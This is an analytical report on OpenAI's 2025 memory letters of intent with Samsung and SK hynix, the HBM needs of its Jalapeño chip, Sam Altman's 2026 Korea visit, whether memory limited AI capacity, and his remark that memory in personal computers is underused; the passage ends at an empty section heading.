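In the best-known comparison, OpenAI's target of 900,000 wafers a month is about 40% of the world's DRAM output. 凤凰网 attributes that estimate to Bloomberg, while TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* (2025) cites Tom's Hardware. The estimate implies world output of 2.25 million wafers a month (900,000 ÷ 0.4). Wccftech gives a lower forecast of 1.955 million for 2026, which would raise OpenAI's share to 46%.

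Contrary Research puts Samsung's capacity in February 2026 at about 680,000 wafers a month and SK hynix's at about 620,000. The target would therefore have taken 69% of the two companies' combined capacity. Contrary Research thinks they could not have supplied that much until about 2029.

As a rough estimate, if each HBM wafer yields 400 usable chips and each accelerator needs 96, then 900,000 wafers a month would equip 3.75 million accelerators.

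The 400 is probably too high. Memory makers keep their yields secret, but industry totals allow a rough estimate:

1. DRAM revenue of $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, at an average of $1.90 per gigabit, corresponds to about 34 billion gigabits a month.
2. Spread over 1.955 to 2.25 million wafers, that is 15,000 to 17,300 gigabits per wafer.
3. By TrendForce's estimates for the end of 2026, HBM takes 22% of wafers but supplies only 9% of bits. An HBM wafer therefore yields about 41% of the average, or 6,100 to 7,100 gigabits.
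4. Each memory chip in a Rubin GPU holds 24 gigabits, so an HBM wafer yields about 256 to 295 usable chips.

The estimate combines figures from different research firms and assumes that factories run at full capacity, so it could easily be off by a fifth. It implies that the industry makes about 36 billion gigabits of HBM a year. The Mainstream's *Samsung to supply HBM4 memory for OpenAI’s next-gen AI chip* (2026) puts Samsung's share at 11 billion, or 30% of that total, which is close to Counterpoint's independent estimate that Samsung had 33% of HBM revenue.

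The table converts the number of accelerators to electric power at 2.5 kilowatts each, based on Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 Rubin GPUs.

| | Simple assumption | Estimate from 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Usable chips per HBM wafer | 400 | 256–295 |
| Chips per accelerator | 96 | 96 |
| Accelerators per month | 3.75 million | 2.4–2.8 million |
| Power they would need | 9.4 GW | 6.0–6.9 GW |

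These figures use SK's assumption that every wafer is HBM. Samsung's broader description is more realistic, because a Vera Rubin rack also holds 27 to 54 terabytes of conventional DRAM. A conventional wafer stores about 2.9 times as many bits as an HBM wafer, so a complete rack needs 1.45 to 1.9 times as many wafers as its HBM alone. On that basis, 900,000 wafers a month would support roughly 3 to 5 gigawatts of new data centers every month.

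The cost has changed even more than the supply. In 2025 analysts valued 900,000 wafers at more than 100 trillion won ($70 billion), according to *Stargate Deepens Samsung-OpenAI Partnership*. If that covered only one month's production, each wafer would cost about $78,000, more than ten times the average at the time, so the analysts were probably valuing a full year's production at the target rate. At third-quarter 2026 prices, 40% of the world's DRAM would cost about $310 billion a year.

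### The data centers OpenAI planned

In September 2025 OpenAI said it would build five more Stargate data centers with SoftBank and Oracle, raising the planned total to 7 gigawatts, TechCrunch reported. The first Stargate site, in Abilene, was planned at 1.2 gigawatts. Oracle and OpenAI considered enlarging it to 2 gigawatts but dropped the idea in March 2026 after failing to agree on financing, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM*. OpenAI had also changed its capacity requirements several times.

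The Korean projects are much smaller. Kim Yong-beom described two data centers, to be run as joint ventures with Samsung and SK, with an initial capacity of 20 megawatts, enough for about 8,000 Rubin GPUs. OpenAI's agreement with SK Telecom concerns a site in the southwest of the country. Under Samsung's letter of intent, its construction and shipbuilding companies would also develop floating data centers with OpenAI. These would need no land and less energy for cooling, but Samsung acknowledged that such designs were rare because of their technical complexity.

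At an AI summit in San Francisco in July 2026, the Korean government announced plans by Korean and foreign companies for AI data centers totaling 5 gigawatts (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력*). Altman attended, but 박 does not say how much of that capacity, if any, is for OpenAI.

The memory for all 7 gigawatts of the 2025 Stargate plan, including conventional DRAM, would take about two months to make at the target rate. OpenAI also had a plan with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts of computing. Even if none of that overlapped with the Stargate sites, the memory for both would take less than six months to make. Data centers need new machines every few years, but replacements on that scale would not require 900,000 wafers every month.

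The target is therefore far more than the sites OpenAI had announced would need. It is much closer to an ambition Altman described on his blog in September 2025, a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. That would be a little over 4 gigawatts a month, within the range that 900,000 wafers could support.

Setting a large target also helped OpenAI because memory makers decide on new factories years in advance and are more likely to build if a major customer predicts enormous demand. If demand then falls short, the makers bear most of the loss and every buyer gets cheaper memory. No evidence shows that OpenAI inflated the target for this reason, but a letter of intent let it encourage construction without paying for it.

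### Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip

In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first accelerator (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI designed it for inference, Broadcom turned the design into a finished chip layout, and Celestica helps build the racks. TSMC manufactures the processor on a 3-nanometer process.

Because OpenAI cannot use Jalapeño to train new models, it still depends heavily on other companies' accelerators. In Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), Richard Ho, the hardware chief who traveled to Korea with Altman, named Nvidia and AMD among the suppliers OpenAI would continue to need. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, OpenAI's partnership with Nvidia may account for up to $600 billion of computing by 2030. Nvidia obtains the HBM for all of its GPUs, so OpenAI itself has to obtain only a small part of the HBM it uses.

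The amount of memory OpenAI needs for Jalapeño depends on how many of the chips it builds and how much memory each one has. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 15.4 terabytes per second, with each HBM4 wire running at 10 gigabits per second. A stack with 2,048 such wires delivers 2.56 terabytes per second, so the chip has six stacks. If they are 12-layer stacks like Rubin's, each holds 36 gigabytes, for a total of 216 gigabytes per chip.

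A full system has 128 Jalapeño chips and draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, not counting the building's cooling. Each of its 16 host computers has 1.5 terabytes of conventional DRAM. The table shows what larger installations would need.

| | One system | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño chips | 128 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| HBM4 | 27.6 TB | 17,300 TB | 173,000 TB |
| Conventional DRAM | 24 TB | 15,000 TB | 150,000 TB |

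A gigawatt of Jalapeños would use about 1.4 billion gigabits of HBM4, or an eighth of Samsung's estimated HBM output for 2026. At the $3 to $5.50 per gigabit that TrendForce forecasts for 2027, the HBM would cost $4 to $8 billion. OpenAI could realistically buy that much, but Samsung would have to set it aside well in advance.

Shan and colleagues explain that OpenAI chose the fastest HBM it could get because the chip's design depends on reading memory quickly. This may have favored Samsung, because SK hynix was late with its own HBM4. Shan and colleagues think Samsung is the likely supplier.

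In March the Korea Economic Daily reported that Samsung would supply up to 800 million gigabits of 12-layer HBM4 for OpenAI's custom processor in the second half of 2026 (cited in Yang, 2026, *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project*). The newspaper relied on unnamed industry sources, and Samsung declined to comment. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Allocates 50%+ of Pyeongtaek Foundry Capacity to HBM4 Base Die* (2026) describes Samsung as the exclusive supplier and OpenAI as its third-largest HBM4 customer that year, after Nvidia and AMD. That account also draws on the Korea Economic Daily, so it does not independently confirm the March report.

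The 800 million gigabits would supply about 460,000 Jalapeños, which is hard to reconcile with the chip's schedule. In August OpenAI told Axios that it expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. Shan and colleagues expected production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the chips coming at the end of that year, and described 100 megawatts as the next goal. Reaching that goal would take only about 140 million gigabits. The reported volume was a maximum, so Samsung may have delivered much less in 2026. Alternatively, OpenAI may be stockpiling memory for 2027.

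OpenAI may still struggle to get enough HBM for the chip. Tom's Hardware warned in September 2025 that HBM makers were giving priority to existing customers, and that neither Broadcom nor OpenAI could control this. By July 2026 Broadcom had signed its own agreement with Samsung, covering HBM for Broadcom's next accelerators through 2030. But Broadcom also designs chips for Google and Meta, so OpenAI cannot assume it will receive any particular share of that supply.

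### Samsung and OpenAI's later chips

OpenAI was "deep in development" on a second chip in August, Axios reported, and had started planning a third. Samsung could supply the memory for these chips, manufacture the processors, or do both.

Samsung had offered more than memory from the beginning. Its 2025 statement on the letter of intent also mentioned its contract chipmaking and its ability to combine processors and memory in one package. In September 2026, Harrison Kim of OpenAI Korea spoke of "joint production and research". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* concluded from this that OpenAI might use both Samsung and TSMC as manufacturers. TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) cites a more cautious Korean report, which considered it too early to speak of an order because nobody had disclosed the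 manufacturer, process or volume.

The evidence better supports the cautious reading. "Production" could refer to HBM, which Samsung was already reported to be making for Jalapeño, and Kim then discussed the growing importance of memory. He also had good reason to praise a large Korean customer at a press conference in Seoul.

Even so, OpenAI has practical reasons to consider Samsung. Analysts at Eugene Investment & Securities think TSMC is struggling to meet demand for its most advanced processes (권 and 황, 2026, *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의*). OpenAI's rival Anthropic has also reportedly looked at Samsung's 2-nanometer process and packaging, though its talks were at an early stage.

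Memory and contract chipmaking are also becoming harder to separate. Samsung reportedly planned to use more than half of its contract chipmaking capacity at Pyeongtaek for HBM4 base dies. In later generations of HBM, customers will be able to have the base die designed for their own accelerator. OpenAI would need to work with a memory maker on such a design long before the chip went into production.

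### What became of the letters of intent

OpenAI, Samsung and SK have not announced a binding contract under the letters, a delivered volume or a revised target. In November 2026 Jie still described the 900,000 wafers as a target. The best evidence that the letters led to any supply is the reported HBM4 deal for Jalapeño. Delivering all 800 million gigabits over six months would take about 20,000 wafers a month, or roughly 2% of the target.

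OpenAI may have signed an agreement since then without announcing it. It could be one of the ten unnamed customers with long-term Samsung agreements. OpenAI also gets some of the memory for its data centers through Nvidia, Oracle and others, but nobody has published how much.

Broadcom's agreement with Samsung, like the 2025 letters, describes an intention to do business and is not a firm order. Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung had won a contract worth more than $200 billion. The companies' press release, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom Expand Strategic Collaboration Across Memory and Foundry Technologies* (2026), describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding and the $200 billion as an estimate for memory and chipmaking together.

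The Deep Dive argues that the letters distorted the memory market even though they obliged nobody to buy anything. It says that other manufacturers and buyers reacted to demand that might never appear, and that Micron closed its consumer brand as a result. Contract prices began to rise unusually fast in the same quarter, which fits this argument, and the letters may well have made some buyers hurry to secure supplies.

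They cannot explain the shortage that followed, though. A year later, as far as anyone knows, OpenAI had taken only a tiny part of the 900,000 wafers, yet Samsung and SK hynix were selling everything they made at several times the old prices. If the shortage had been caused mainly by OpenAI's unfulfilled plans, memory makers would have had chips left over by then.

### What Altman could have asked for

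Nobody has reported a specific request that Altman made in October 2026. The table separates what sources have reported about each need from inferences about the visit.

| Possible request | Reported | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| HBM for OpenAI's own chips | Samsung is supplying HBM4 for Jalapeño | OpenAI wanted more for 2027, or newer HBM for its second chip |
| Conventional DRAM for servers | The 2025 letter covers Samsung's DRAM in general, and each Jalapeño system uses 24 TB | OpenAI wanted Samsung to reserve server modules for it |
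| Priority in 2028 and later | Samsung was negotiating long-term agreements with ten more customers | OpenAI was one of them, or wanted to be |
| Chip manufacturing and packaging | OpenAI's Korean head spoke of joint production and research | Altman or Ho discussed an order for a later chip |

More HBM for 2027 would have been the most urgent request but also the hardest to grant. Jalapeño's production will rise during 2027, but Samsung had already sold all its HBM for that year. Those sales may have included OpenAI's share. If they did not, or if the share was too small, Samsung could have supplied more only by taking stacks from another customer or by producing more than planned.

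A request about later years is more plausible. OpenAI's second chip will need HBM after 2027, and Samsung was looking for customers willing to commit for five years. An industry source told Jie that long-term relationships with Samsung and SK hynix were becoming more important because buyers had less flexibility in a shortage. OpenAI could also have offered a manufacturing order to Samsung's contract chipmaking business, which badly needs orders, as part of the request.

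Server DRAM is the least likely reason for Altman to visit Samsung in person, because the companies that build and run OpenAI's servers can buy ordinary modules themselves. In a severe shortage, OpenAI might still want to reserve modules itself, since a rack needs them as much as it needs HBM.

### How AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom approached Samsung

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, made her second trip to Korea of 2026 on October 7, a little over three weeks before Altman's visit. She had to cut the trip to one day because of an urgent appointment in Washington, but she still met the heads of Samsung's chip division and SK hynix. She said AMD depended on the Korean supply chain and wanted partnerships of three to five years or more, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *AMD 리사 수, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 연쇄 회동…HBM 동맹 강화* (2026).

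Su spent three hours and 16 minutes at Samsung in a meeting and dinner with Jun Young-hyun and other executives, 권 and 황 reported. Kim Jaejune, who runs Samsung's memory sales, met her in the lobby. AMD's chief technology officer came with her. Su gave no details of any contract, so her trip produced no more announced supply than Altman's did. But she met with the people who sell memory, while most of Altman's audience came from other businesses.

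In March, AMD (2026) had already signed a more specific agreement with Samsung, a memorandum under which Samsung would be the main supplier of HBM4 for the MI455X accelerator. It also covered DDR5 for AMD's next server processors and talks about having Samsung manufacture future AMD products. The memorandum was not a purchase contract either, but it tied the memory to products with a launch schedule, while OpenAI's letter of intent tied it only to Stargate as a whole.

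Samsung hoped to turn its memory sales to AMD into manufacturing orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*. Nvidia's dealings with Samsung also combine memory and manufacturing. At a conference in March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a manufacturing partnership with Samsung and praised its HBM4, The Express Tribune reported. Huang met Jun in Seoul on June 8 and discussed HBM4E, the generations up to HBM5, and manufacturing Nvidia's LP40 inference chip, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026). Broadcom's memorandum covers both HBM and production on Samsung's 2-nanometer process.

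OpenAI has less to offer Samsung than Nvidia and AMD do. Those companies have bought memory for years and sell accelerators to many customers, so Samsung can expect their orders to continue even if one of those customers drops out. OpenAI's chip has barely entered production, and OpenAI is its only user. OpenAI's best bargaining points are possible orders for later chips and the size of its future demand, but future demand counts for less when Samsung can already sell everything it makes.

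AMD and Nvidia compete with OpenAI for Samsung's HBM, but they also supply OpenAI with accelerators. Some of the memory that Su and Huang secure will therefore end up in OpenAI's data centers. If Samsung moves HBM from AMD and Nvidia to Jalapeño, OpenAI could get fewer GPUs.

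## How the reports tied the visit to limits on AI capacity

Tom's Hardware (November 1), Jie in the Korea Herald (November 2) and TechRadar (November 6) linked Altman's trip to the shortage of AI computing capacity. Their combined argument is that AI companies need memory to add capacity, but memory is scarce, so Altman visited the two largest memory makers to get it.

The conclusion is plausible, but the premises could all be true even if Altman had come to sell ChatGPT. The reasoning also assumes that memory is what limits capacity. If OpenAI were mainly waiting for electricity, more HBM would help it little.

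### What each outlet had evidence for

| Step | Tom's Hardware | Jie | TechRadar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies need more capacity | OpenAI wants to expand, credited to Bloomberg | OpenAI is expanding and designing its own chips | Microsoft's results and OpenAI's pause in sign-ups |
| Memory is scarce | Samsung and SK hynix's share of HBM revenue | The makers' sales statements and TrendForce's price forecast | The makers' sales statements and Altman's podcast remarks |
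| Altman came for memory | Stated as fact in the headline | Memory was one of two problems he faced | A "reasonable reading" |

Tom's Hardware's figure of 83% for Samsung and SK hynix's combined share of HBM revenue is weak evidence of a shortage. Their share would be the same in a glut if every supplier's sales fell by the same proportion. The figure explains why a buyer short of HBM would go to Korea, but it doesn't show whether the buyer is short of it.

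Jie had better evidence of scarcity but made a more limited claim. Her article says the discussion at Samsung focused on using AI to make businesses more competitive, and it presents memory and financing as problems Altman already had when he arrived. Wang similarly wrote that tight supplies had made OpenAI's partnerships more important.

TechRadar explained the reasoning most fully. It argued that capacity had replaced demand as the "binding constraint" on AI, and cited Altman, who had described a "very supply-constrained environment" on the Cheeky Pint podcast two days before the trip. Altman knows OpenAI's position better than any reporter, but he also benefits if suppliers believe him and build more factories.

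박 offered another explanation, interpreting the trip as a follow-up to the July AI summit in San Francisco, meant to strengthen cooperation on both AI and chips. According to *Sam Altman* (Han, 2026), the partnerships OpenAI discussed with South Korea's government and companies at the time of that summit included large-scale adoption of ChatGPT and support for cybersecurity. A follow-up to those talks could have been about software as easily as memory.

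### What Altman told Samsung's executives about memory

On November 11, after all three articles had appeared, the Korean newspaper Financial News published excerpts from a record of the question-and-answer session in Yongin. They are the best evidence so far of what Altman said there, and they show that memory came up, although Samsung's summary of the session had not mentioned it.

Asked whether demand for AI, memory and data centers might level off or slow in the next five to ten years, Altman said there would be short-term ups and downs. He said that people had counted some demand twice, and mentioned the dispute over whether "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out GPUs, were in a bubble. He said that only OpenAI and Anthropic were really driving large increases in demand, so supply shocks and an uneasy period might follow.

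He was much more confident about the long term. He said the heaviest user consumed about 100,000 tokens a month in early 2020 and 100 billion a month in early 2026, a millionfold increase. He expected robots, spacecraft, scientific research and AI that writes custom software on the spot to push use far higher.

Asked about the biggest bottleneck in expanding AI, Altman listed the supply chain, financing, safety and public acceptance, and the time companies need to change how they work. He said the chip supply chain and data center infrastructure would be the largest limits for the next few years, and that the supply chain needed more investment.

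These answers give the memory interpretation some support. Altman told an audience that included the head of Samsung's chip division that chips were limiting AI and that suppliers should invest more. But a new memory factory takes more than three years to build, so this was advice about the end of the decade, not a request for chips in 2027. "Chip supply chain" also covers processors and packaging, and some of Samsung's other companies build data centers. Financial News reports an analysis that Altman's willingness to make such a short trip proves how urgent the memory shortage is. Other outlets had drawn the same inference, but the published answers do not include a request for supply.

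His warning about short-term demand is also odd, because a memory buyer who wants a factory built would normally play down the risk of a slump. Altman may have been giving his honest view. The warning could also help OpenAI, because a supplier who believes only two companies have real growth behind their orders might serve those two first.

### Capacity at Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI

Microsoft's results for the quarter ending September 30, 2026 are good evidence of a general shortage. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said that customer demand still exceeded supply, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% to $33.2 billion. Engineers contributed part of that growth by getting more out of Microsoft's existing GPUs, CPUs and storage, which freed capacity for customers building AI applications.

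Microsoft's capital spending is harder to interpret. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, reported that it came to $45.2 billion, below the company's forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood explained that some computing capacity from outside companies would arrive later than planned, but neither outlet reported that she attributed the delay to memory. A supplier can be late because it lacks servers, or because its building is unfinished or has no power.

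Microsoft spent about three quarters of the money, or $34 billion, on equipment with a short life. TechRadar gives GPUs and CPUs as examples, while 格隆汇 gives memory chips. Both can be right, since a server contains all of them, but the $34 billion doesn't show how much Microsoft spent on memory. Higher memory prices also raise spending without adding capacity, so the total is a poor measure of how much computing Microsoft gained.

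The shortage is clearer in OpenAI's case, but its cause is just as unclear. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan while it added capacity. Its computing capacity had already grown 9.5-fold since 2023, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*. OpenAI's product head, Thibault Sottiaux, explained that the Pro plan put the most strain on its systems. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI призупиняє підписки Pro через попит на Astra* that cheaper plans and the service for software developers stayed open.

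The timing points to a sudden rise in demand. OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, and by September 9 Sottiaux was warning that a pause might be necessary. A month earlier, OpenAI had raised usage limits for its coding agent, Codex. Memory had been scarce all year, so the shortage alone can't explain why OpenAI went from raising limits in August to turning away its best-paying individual customers in September. But the shortage may have made the pause more likely by leaving OpenAI with less spare capacity when Astra arrived and making it harder to add capacity quickly.

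xAI, the AI company that is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, belongs in a different category. On the last weekend of October, some users of its agent, Grok Bot, found that they had suddenly run out of their weekly allowance. For some, recorded usage had jumped from 50% to 100%, according to Сизов (2026), in *Ілон Маск обмежує ліміти Grok Bot через «неприйнятно високі» витрати*. Musk explained on X that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue". He was replying to a user who had run out four days early and asked for a reset, TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* reported.

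A company can have idle GPUs and still limit a service that loses money on every request. TechRadar acknowledged this, discussing Grok Bot under a heading that said capacity alone does not solve AI's problems. Expensive memory could still have contributed, because it raises the cost of the machines that serve each request. But Musk did not mention memory, and a service can also lose money because its subscriptions are too cheap or its users are unusually active.

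### How one missing part leaves the others idle

An AI data center needs several things at once, and the scarcest of them sets its capacity:

working accelerators = the smallest of (processors, HBM ÷ HBM per accelerator, packaging capacity, power ÷ power per accelerator, spaces in finished buildings)

Suppose a company has planned a 100-megawatt data center and can get the following parts. Each accelerator needs as much power and memory as Nvidia's Rubin GPU.

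| Part | Amount available | Accelerators it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 100 MW | 40,000 |
| Processors | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| HBM4 | 8,640 TB | 30,000 |

The company can run 30,000 accelerators. It has 6,000 more processors that it can't use and pays for 25 megawatts of power capacity that it doesn't need yet. Another 10% of HBM would let it run 3,000 more accelerators, while another 10% of power would add none. With 20% more HBM, it would use all its processors, and additional memory wouldn't help until it got more processors.

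In a real shortage, though, engineers can change how much memory each accelerator has. With an average of 240 GB instead of 288 GB, the same HBM would be enough for all 36,000 processors. Each one could then hold fewer conversations at a time, so the company would have more machines but might not be able to serve more users. A memory shortage can therefore reduce capacity even when every processor is in use. Power is less flexible in one respect, because a GPU can't run without it, although operators can save some by running their chips more slowly.

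The limit can also differ between companies and change within months. Some cloud companies have empty, powered buildings and need chips, while others have chips in storage and need somewhere to install them. Both would say that demand exceeds their capacity.

### Whether memory was the main limit

The best evidence that memory was limiting AI equipment is Nvidia's reported decision to halve the conventional DRAM on its Vera CPU modules. Nvidia would have had little reason to do this if buildings or processors had been limiting its sales much more than memory was.

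Conventional DRAM prices rose fivefold to sixfold over the year, which is also consistent with a memory shortage limiting AI capacity. When one part is scarce, buyers will pay a great deal for it, because each extra unit lets them use other equipment they have already bought. Phone and computer makers also influenced the price by bidding for DRAM, but AI companies were the buyers most able to pay.

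Prices are less useful for comparing memory with other parts. Regulators often control electricity prices, and a contract chipmaker such as TSMC may keep prices fairly steady for regular customers and make them wait. A shortage of power or chipmaking can therefore lead to delays rather than a sixfold price increase.

There were signs of trouble in each of those areas too. TSMC was reportedly short of capacity on its most advanced processes, which are used to make the processors in AI accelerators. A specialized factory then mounts the finished processors beside the HBM on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Even a designer with plenty of processors and HBM can't produce accelerators to sell without packaging capacity.

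A year earlier, Microsoft had been most concerned about power and buildings. On the BG2 podcast in autumn 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to a power supply. Memory prices were only beginning their steepest rise then, so his remark doesn't show what limited Microsoft in 2026. But grid connections and buildings take a long time to complete, and the same problem could explain the late deliveries Hood described.

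Financing problems can stop a project before a shortage of any of these parts does. Oracle and OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion over financing, so more HBM from Samsung would not have saved it unless the memory had been cheap enough to lower the cost of the whole site.

Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which supports the claim that computing in general was becoming scarce. But the estimate covers capacity as a whole, so it can't show which part was limiting it.

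To identify that part, an analyst would need to know what was sitting unused. Processors waiting for HBM would point to a shortage of memory, and finished GPUs in a warehouse would point to a shortage of power or buildings. Empty halls with working power would suggest that operators lacked servers or the money to buy them. Delivery times for each part would also help, as would the reasons suppliers gave Microsoft for being late. The most direct test would be to estimate how many more accelerators a company could have switched on that quarter with 10% more of each part in turn. Nvidia, TSMC and the large cloud companies have much of this information but have good commercial reasons to keep it private.

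Memory was very probably one of the main limits on new AI servers in 2026 and will probably remain one in 2027, because HBM output will still fall short of demand. The evidence does not establish that memory was the main limit on OpenAI. Altman cited chips and data center infrastructure together, and OpenAI's pause in September followed the release of an unusually popular model.

### OpenAI's ability to pay

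Jie wrote that when Altman arrived, he also had to raise the billions of dollars needed to build OpenAI's infrastructure, while investors were demanding clearer returns. This affects his chances of getting memory because Samsung cannot meet demand and now chooses among its customers.

In November 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualized revenue above $20 billion by the end of that year. Spread evenly, the commitments would cost $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI had given investors a lower target of about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. Memory has since become more expensive, so that money will buy less computing.

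Microsoft is in a much stronger financial position than OpenAI. 格隆汇 put its operating profit for the September quarter at $45.9 billion, slightly more than its capital spending. A memory maker can therefore expect Microsoft to pay for its orders out of profits from its existing business. OpenAI's largest plans depend on very fast growth, on investors and lenders, or on partners such as Oracle that buy the equipment and rent it out.

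How much this matters depends on the size of the order. The HBM for a gigawatt of Jalapeños would cost about $4 to $8 billion. If Samsung asked for advance commitments of about 22%, the proportion Micron's customers gave, OpenAI would have to put up roughly $0.9 to $1.8 billion, which a company of its size could manage.

The OpenAI letters of intent cover 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, which would cost about $310 billion a year. That is about three times OpenAI's annual revenue, even if revenue had grown fivefold from the $20 billion rate to $100 billion. No memory maker could safely reserve that much output for OpenAI based on OpenAI's finances alone.

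Samsung would take little risk by promising OpenAI standard memory for 2027, because if OpenAI failed to pay, other customers would want the chips and might even pay more. The risk would be greater in 2028 and 2029, when a slump could leave Samsung without other buyers. HBM with a base die designed for an OpenAI chip would be riskier still, because Samsung could not easily sell it to anyone else. A deposit would cover part of the loss. A memory maker that doubted OpenAI's finances could ask for a larger deposit or decline to reserve chips for the later years.

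Altman's own comments give suppliers reason to be cautious. According to Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, he said at a Semafor event on November 16 that many suppliers were planning around the same few buyers. AI shares were falling when he spoke, and Nvidia's had lost almost 29% in a month. Altman had told Samsung's executives that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were behind most of the growth. If so, a problem at either company would affect memory makers through several customers at once.

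The double counting he described in Yongin is a particular risk with OpenAI because so many companies buy equipment on its behalf. OpenAI might tell Samsung how much memory it expects to need, while Oracle orders servers for an OpenAI data center and Nvidia orders HBM for the GPUs in them. A memory maker that added up all three would count the same stacks three times. To avoid this, Samsung would need to know which of OpenAI's needs were already included in orders from Nvidia, Broadcom and the cloud companies.

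Samsung's executives also asked Altman whether heavy investment was putting pressure on profits. Financial News reports that he called this the central issue and said OpenAI could get ahead by building cheaper infrastructure than anyone else and selling tokens in huge quantities at low margins. He added that OpenAI's investments in efficiency, including its own chips, were beginning to pay off.

That strategy makes OpenAI sensitive to what Samsung charges. Suppose OpenAI sells tokens for $100 that cost it $90 to produce, including $30 for memory. If memory becomes a third more expensive, the cost rises to $100 and the profit disappears. OpenAI could raise its prices or use memory more efficiently, but a contract with a price ceiling would protect it directly. OpenAI therefore has a reason to seek a long-term agreement even if it can already get enough chips, and Samsung has a reason to demand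 a substantial deposit in return.

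## Altman's argument that memory in personal computers is wasted

In an interview released two days before he spoke at Samsung, Altman said that data centers make better use of scarce memory than personal computers do. The interviewer was John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe and host of the podcast *Cheeky Pint*. The remark shows that Altman was thinking about the shortage, though he was discussing who should have the world's memory rather than where OpenAI would buy its own.

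Altman was talking about local inference, which means running an AI model on a computer at home. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*, which places the passage at the 29-minute mark, he was responding to the assumption that people will run open models on machines they already own or want to build. He said it was "quite terrible", "from a global allocation perspective", for everybody to keep some of the world's limited DRAM in a computer that used it 5% of the time. In a "very supply-constrained environment", he added, "you want maximum utilization in a cloud". EconoTimes' *Altman Calls for Fuller Cloud Memory Use as DRAM Supply Tightens* (2026) reports that he also argued local open-source AI would not remove the need for data centers.

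### What sharing can save

A gigabyte of memory that is in use 5% of the time is active for 72 minutes a day. If a data center keeps the same gigabyte in use 60% of the time, an illustrative figure, it is active for more than 14 hours a day, or twelve times as long.

Sharing memory would save it because people use their computers at different times. Suppose 100 people each own a desktop with 32 GB of memory, 3,200 GB in all, and each uses it 5% of the time. On average, five people are using their computers at any moment, and they need 160 GB. A shared pool of 267 GB would be 60% in use on average. It would run short about 6% of the time, when nine or more people wanted their 32 GB at once. With 10,000 people and a pool a hundred times larger, chance alone would almost never cause a shortage.

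AI models strengthen the case for sharing, because many users can share one copy of the weights. Two Rubin GPUs with a combined 576 GB of HBM can hold Qwen3-235B-A22B and the caches for 67 conversations of 8,192 tokens. If those 67 people ran the same model at home at the same precision, each would need their own 470 GB copy, and together they would need about 31,600 GB, 55 times as much. Sharing saves this much memory even when all 67 use the model at once.

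HBM takes three to four times as much silicon per gigabyte as the DRAM in a home computer. Measured by wafer area, the 55-fold saving therefore falls to 14- to 18-fold, and the twelvefold difference in working hours falls to three- to fourfold. But HBM is far faster, so each gigabyte does more work per hour of use.

Most people running a model at home would choose one smaller than 470 GB that fits in memory they may have bought for other reasons, such as games or video editing. Running the model there requires no additional memory. Altman's argument is much stronger against buying an extra 128 GB just to run a model occasionally.

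### Where the 5% comes from

EconoTimes noted that Altman did not explain how he measured the 5%. The figure is a reasonable guess for a home computer used for about an hour a day. But a person who works at a computer for 40 hours a week uses it 24% of the time, and a data center at 60% would then have an advantage of only 2.5 to one.

The GamesRadar+ opinion article *If Sam Altman thinks gaming PCs only use RAM 5% of the time* called the remark "dangerously inaccurate". But it conceded that Altman probably didn't mean active players and suggested that he was thinking of old or idle machines. Even a keen player who spends two hours a day at the computer uses it only about 8% of the time, so the 5% figure is more plausible than the article suggests.

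The figure also depends on what counts as use. An operating system fills much of a computer's spare memory with recently opened files so that they load faster. If that counts, most of the memory is in use whenever the computer is on. If only the moments when a processor reads or writes the data count, the share is much lower, but it is low in data centers too. Arya and colleagues estimated it at 5.6% for Microsoft's Deep Research with every cache kept for the whole session, almost exactly Altman's figure for personal computers. Operators can raise the share by deleting or moving idle caches, but a fair comparison has to apply the same definition to personal computers and data centers.

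Data centers also have busy and quiet hours. If 40% of the people in the example wanted their computers at the same time every evening, the shared pool would need 40% of the original memory. It would be busy only 12.5% of the time on average, and its advantage over separate computers would fall from twelvefold to 2.5-fold. A worldwide service can reduce this problem by serving Asia while Europe sleeps, but it still needs spare capacity for sudden increases in demand.

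### How much memory data centers could gain

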